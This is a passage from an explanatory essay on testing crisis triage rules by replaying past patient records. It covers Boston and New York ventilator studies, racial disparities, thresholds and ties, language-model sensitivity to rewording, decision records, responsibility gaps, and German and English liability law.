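Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, test triage rules by simulation, because no hospital could ethically use a rule on half of its patients and count the deaths. Researchers take the records of patients a hospital has already treated, suppose that it had too little equipment, and work out whom the rule would have turned away. They know which of those patients survived with treatment, but not what would have happened without it, so they usually assume that everyone turned away would have died. Walsh and colleagues check how much this assumption affects the results by rerunning the simulation assuming that only 70% or 90% of the survivors would have died without treatment.

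### A score that ignored race

In April 2020, hospitals around Boston were close to running out of ventilators and intensive-care beds. Massachusetts had published a scoring system for such shortages, and one hospital network began to score its patients in advance. It found enough extra equipment and never had to use the scores. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (2022), Riviello, Dechen and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the network had used them.

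One study included 498 adults in intensive care at six hospitals, of whom 79 identified as Black and 298 as White. Each patient received one to four points for organ failure and zero, two or four points for poor long-term prospects. Patients with a total of one or two points had the highest priority, followed by those with three to five, then those with six or more. The score did not include race, yet 15.2% of Black patients were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients.

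The score seemed to predict deaths almost as accurately for Black patients as for White patients. When one patient who died in hospital was compared with one who survived, the patient who died had the worse score about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 76% among Black patients and 78% among White patients. The more likely explanation is that Black patients were sicker when they arrived, and far more of them had Covid-19. A score that puts the sickest patients last will turn away more people from any group that arrives sicker, even if every prediction is right, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed this.

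Riviello and colleagues then simulated two shortages among the 244 patients who had needed a ventilator, and compared allocation by the score with 10,000 random lotteries for the same number of ventilators. They counted an excess death for each patient who survived in reality but would have gone without a ventilator in the simulation.

| Excess deaths | Severe shortage (140 go without) | Milder shortage (30 go without) |
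|---|---|---|
| Black patients, using the score | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |
| All other patients, using the score | 58 of 203 (28.6%) | 6 of 203 (3.0%) |
| Everyone, using the score | 76 (31.2%) | 8 (3.3%) |
| Everyone, using a lottery | 88 (35.9%) | 23 (9.6%) |

The racial gap in the severe shortage was borderline statistically significant, and the milder shortage involved too few deaths to show anything about race. The lottery led to more deaths than the score in both shortages, though the difference was significant only in the milder one. The lottery's two figures are slightly inconsistent, because it should pick would-be survivors to go without at the same rate each time, but they made up 88 of 140 picks (63%) in the severe shortage and 23 of 30 (77%) in the milder one. At 63%, the lottery would lead to about 19 deaths in the milder shortage, still more than twice as many as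 the score.

A lottery did not consistently help any racial group either, so replacing the score with one would probably have led to more deaths without making the result fairer. Riviello and colleagues suggest considering adding a correction for racism to the score. This would conflict with rules that restrict the use of personal features, such as Germany's. Giving extra priority to people from poor neighbourhoods would avoid that conflict, but it might not have closed the gap, since their scores did not differ significantly from other people's.

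### Comparing groups

Other hospitals have had different results. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* reports no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority among 1,127 patients in two American hospitals. In Rochester, New York, the gap was reversed. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) simulated several protocols on 3,707 past admissions, with one ventilator for every two patients. The table shows how many lives three of these protocols saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery.

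| Protocol | Priority levels | Everyone | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bands of organ failure scores | 3 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| The same score without bands | 23 | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| Ten-year age bands | 8 | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |

New York's bands produced the most equal results, but removing them would have saved about 25 more Black patients and 34 more Hispanic patients per 1,000, and about one fewer White patient per 1,000. Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down", because the equality comes mainly from saving fewer people in the groups that could have gained most. Age bands saved the most lives, but a constraint against age discrimination would rule them out.

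A gap between groups is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that the rule has failed. A clearer sign of failure is that one group does much worse than it would under another permitted rule, while others gain little. A hospital's audit would need roughly 300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Boston's. A car company can run the same kind of audit in simulation by counting how often the rule puts passengers, pedestrians and cyclists at risk.

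### Moving the thresholds

Every threshold in the rule is a choice, so testers should vary each one and see who gains and who loses. In the bed case, if urgency breaks ties, A gets the bed when the rule requires less than 76% confidence, B gets it between 76% and 99.8%, and C gets it above that. The usual 95% is well inside B's range, so a small change would not affect who gets the bed. If the hospital had chosen 77%, it would have to explain why it did not choose 75%, which would have given the bed to A.

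The thresholds in a real rule can defeat its purpose. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested New York's guideline on 674 patients from the city's first Covid-19 surge. The guideline lets doctors reassess patients after a trial period and withdraw their ventilators. In the simulation, an average of 164 patients lost a ventilator or never got one. Of these patients, 44.4% had survived in reality, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received the freed ventilators. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but a rule meant to save the most lives may have moved ventilators to people who were less likely to survive.

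The guideline put all patients with a poor outlook in one lowest-priority group and chose among them at random. Walsh and colleagues divided that group into three by current organ failure. Although this change turned away 24 more patients overall, the number of survivors turned away fell from about 73 to 47, only 25.3% of all patients turned away. Because they designed and tested the change on the same patients, another hospital should repeat the test before relying on the change.

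Two reasonable rules can also rank different people last. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* covers 40,439 American admissions. New York's guideline put 9% of them in the lowest-priority group and the other guideline put 4% there, but only 1.6% were in that group under both.

### Counting ties and deferrals

In Herington's data, 86% of patients fell into New York's top band, so two patients picked at random would share a band about 75% of the time, and the lottery would decide between them. When a tie-breaker decides most cases, it has become the main rule, and the designer should either narrow the bands or defend the lottery openly.

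Testing should also count how many decisions the tool defers to people. On the worst day in the New York City replay, 29 patients had to go without a ventilator. If one doctor spent ten minutes on each, the decisions would take almost five hours. If all 29 requests arrived together and the tool waited no more than fifteen minutes for an answer, the doctor would decide one case and the default action would apply to the other 28. Signs that deferral is failing include frequent timeouts and doctors approving nearly every recommendation within seconds.

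Testing a rule on a few invented patients can expose gaps in it before a replay begins. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six American protocols to nine invented patients who needed three ventilators, and no two protocols gave the same result. Nebraska's protocol left five patients tied and gave no instructions for choosing between them. Sohmer and colleagues also list first come, first served as New York's tie-breaker, although the state's 2015 guidelines rejected it, according to Han and Koch. Designers should therefore ask people who did not write the rule to apply it to sample cases, and publish the correct answers with the rule.

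### Describing the same case differently

A rule should give the same answer when only the description of a case changes. A simple score can fail this test if data are missing. Hospitals often count a missing measurement as normal, so a patient can look healthier because nobody did the blood test. In the New York City replay, about 31% of the patients who received top priority on the day of intubation lacked at least three of the six parts of the organ failure score. Of the patients missing that much data, only 20% survived, about the same as in the lowest-priority group.

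Language models are sensitive to much smaller changes. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose between two patients whose expected gains differed by half a year of healthy life. They told the models to focus on clinical factors, then added that the patient with the smaller gain cared for a relative or had a lower income. All four models moved towards that patient on average. In half of the comparisons, the size or direction of the shift also depended significantly on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. The shifts were smaller when the patients' prospects differed more, so testers should concentrate on near-ties.

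Testers also need to measure how often a model's choices change when a case is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote triage cases to emphasise different values without changing the facts. Three small models changed 45% to 58% of their choices, but they also changed 26% to 34% after plain rewording, so only the difference can be attributed to the emphasis.

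There are several ways to write such tests. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has instructions for deleting one inessential sentence or changing a detail such as the weather. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) uses four logically equivalent phrasings of a question, some with a negative. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests for bias by changing only the patient's race or sex in each case. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a test on dental X-rays, adding demographic details changed the diagnosis in 3% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7% for GPT-5.4 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

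Tests should include pressure toward each option, because pushing a system toward one can make it choose the other. In an example from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), a DeepSeek model normally saved six old people over five young ones. When researchers pushed it to save the old, it chose the young in six of eight trials.

Consistent answers can be misleading as well. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. But when 25 doctors voted on the same cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50. A model that confidently gives the same answer to such a case every time will pass a consistency test without ever reporting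 a tie.

### What a decision record must contain

After a death, the family, a court or a regulator should be able to reconstruct the choice from a record that the system made at the time. The table shows such a record for the bed case, with invented times, at a hospital that has not chosen a tie-breaker.

| Entry | Bed case |
|---|---|
| Options considered | The bed for A, B or C; no other hospital could take a patient, and no second bed was due to open in time |
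| Options removed, and why | None |
| Estimates and uncertainty | Gains of 8, 7 and 4 years, each with a standard deviation of 1; short-term risks of death of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60 |
| Result of the tie test | 95% confidence required; A leads B with only 76%, so they are tied; C is behind both |
| Tie-breaker | None stated, so the tool asked a person |
| Person contacted | Triage officer at 02:10 and deputy at 02:18; no answer by 02:25 |
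| Action | Default: the bed goes to B, the more urgent of the two |

The record also needs the software version, the original data and any random number used. If the tool uses a language model, the record must include the model's full input, because Gibson's results show that even an earlier answer can affect the next one. An explanation that the model writes afterwards cannot replace that input. The hospital can test the record by giving it to an outsider and checking whether they reach the same choice. A's family should be able to see A's entries and the reasons for the ranking, but not the other patients' medical details.

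A car's record needs to include the estimated harm on the paths it rejected, so that investigators can check its choice between the lane and the barrier. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data on accidents, near-misses and unplanned swerves, including speed, position and software version, but it does not expressly require those estimates.

### When nobody foresaw the harm

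A complete record may show that somebody died even though everyone did their job carefully. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) imagines a self-driving car on a street where trees cast striped shadows. The sensors miss a child for a few seconds, the car does not ask its passenger to take over until it is too late, and it hits the child. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and foresee, and perhaps nobody could control or foresee this. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap.

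Porter argues that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for the results, even if they later lose control of it. They include the passenger who used the car and the people who designed and approved it. They do not always deserve blame, but Porter would blame them if they were negligent, if they considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and ignored other moral values, or if the car's purpose did not justify the risk.

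One objection is that this asks too much of a careful engineer or passenger. An alternative is to treat such harms as accidents, compensate the victims from insurance and blame nobody, but then nobody has a duty to explain what happened or to fix the car. Porter's distinction can preserve that duty without calling every unlucky engineer a wrongdoer. Holding the machine responsible would not help, since today's systems are not moral agents, as Porter accepts.

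The responsibility gap is narrower for the bounded rule than for most software, because a company that programs a vehicle to steer into the barrier whenever options tie cannot call the resulting injuries to passengers unforeseen. The gap remains for errors no one chose, such as the failure to detect the child.

### Who pays in Germany and England

The law has to decide who compensates the victim even when philosophers disagree about blame.

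| | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Liable for injuries from a defective product, without proof of negligence | Much the same, but it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a product |
| Whoever runs the car | The keeper is liable without fault, up to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries when the car drives itself | The insurer of an authorised self-driving car pays the victim, then can claim against whoever was at fault |
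| Clinician | Liable for care below the professional standard; the hospital answers for its staff | Liable if no responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision; an NHS trust normally pays |

In both countries, an injured passenger or pedestrian can usually get compensation without proving that the car made the wrong choice. But a pedestrian who stepped out carelessly may receive less. A company that wanted to save money could therefore write a rule that favors hitting people with weaker claims, so a regulator should check that the rule does not depend on expected payouts.

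Manufacturers in Germany and England may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is close to a legal version of the responsibility gap, but it does not protect the keeper in Germany or the insurer in England, so the victim is still likely to be paid. A new EU directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. The British government plans to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers driverless cars, fully into force in the second half of 2027.

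Doctors cannot pass their duty of care to a triage tool, and there is little case law on how far they may rely on one. German criminal lawyers generally accept that a doctor who can treat only one of two patients commits no crime by leaving the other untreated. Taking a ventilator from someone who still needs it is much riskier legally. If a German doctor does not record an essential medical step, a court will presume that the doctor did not take it.

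### Whether to publish the rule

Company lawyers may object to writing any of this down. If a company's document said that a car should hit the barrier to spare two pedestrians, the passenger's lawyers would use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The American economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that mock jurors punished a car company more severely when it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The public can react just as harshly. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager appeared to tell a magazine that its driverless cars would protect their occupants first, and after hostile headlines the company denied having made such a choice.

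The risk is real, but keeping the rule secret is poor protection, because the rule is still in the software and a court can order the company to disclose it. Viscusi's jurors were judging a company that had weighed lives against money. Jurors might see the bounded rule differently because it weighs risks to some people against risks to others, though his experiment did not test this.

The best argument for publishing the rule is that the people affected can object before anyone is harmed. Massachusetts published its scoring system on 7 April 2020. Critics warned that counting other illnesses would disadvantage disabled people and minorities, and thirteen days later the state issued a revised version that used life expectancy instead. But Riviello and colleagues examined the scores and found a significant racial difference only in the combined score, not in either measure alone. The critics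 had the rule but no replay to show where the problem was, so a hospital should also publish its test results, including which groups did worse.

Publishing a rule makes it easier to manipulate. A doctor who knows that a patient gets top priority with an organ failure score of seven, but not eight, may be tempted to lower a patient's score. The hospital can look for an unusual number of patients just inside the limit and have a second doctor check their scores.
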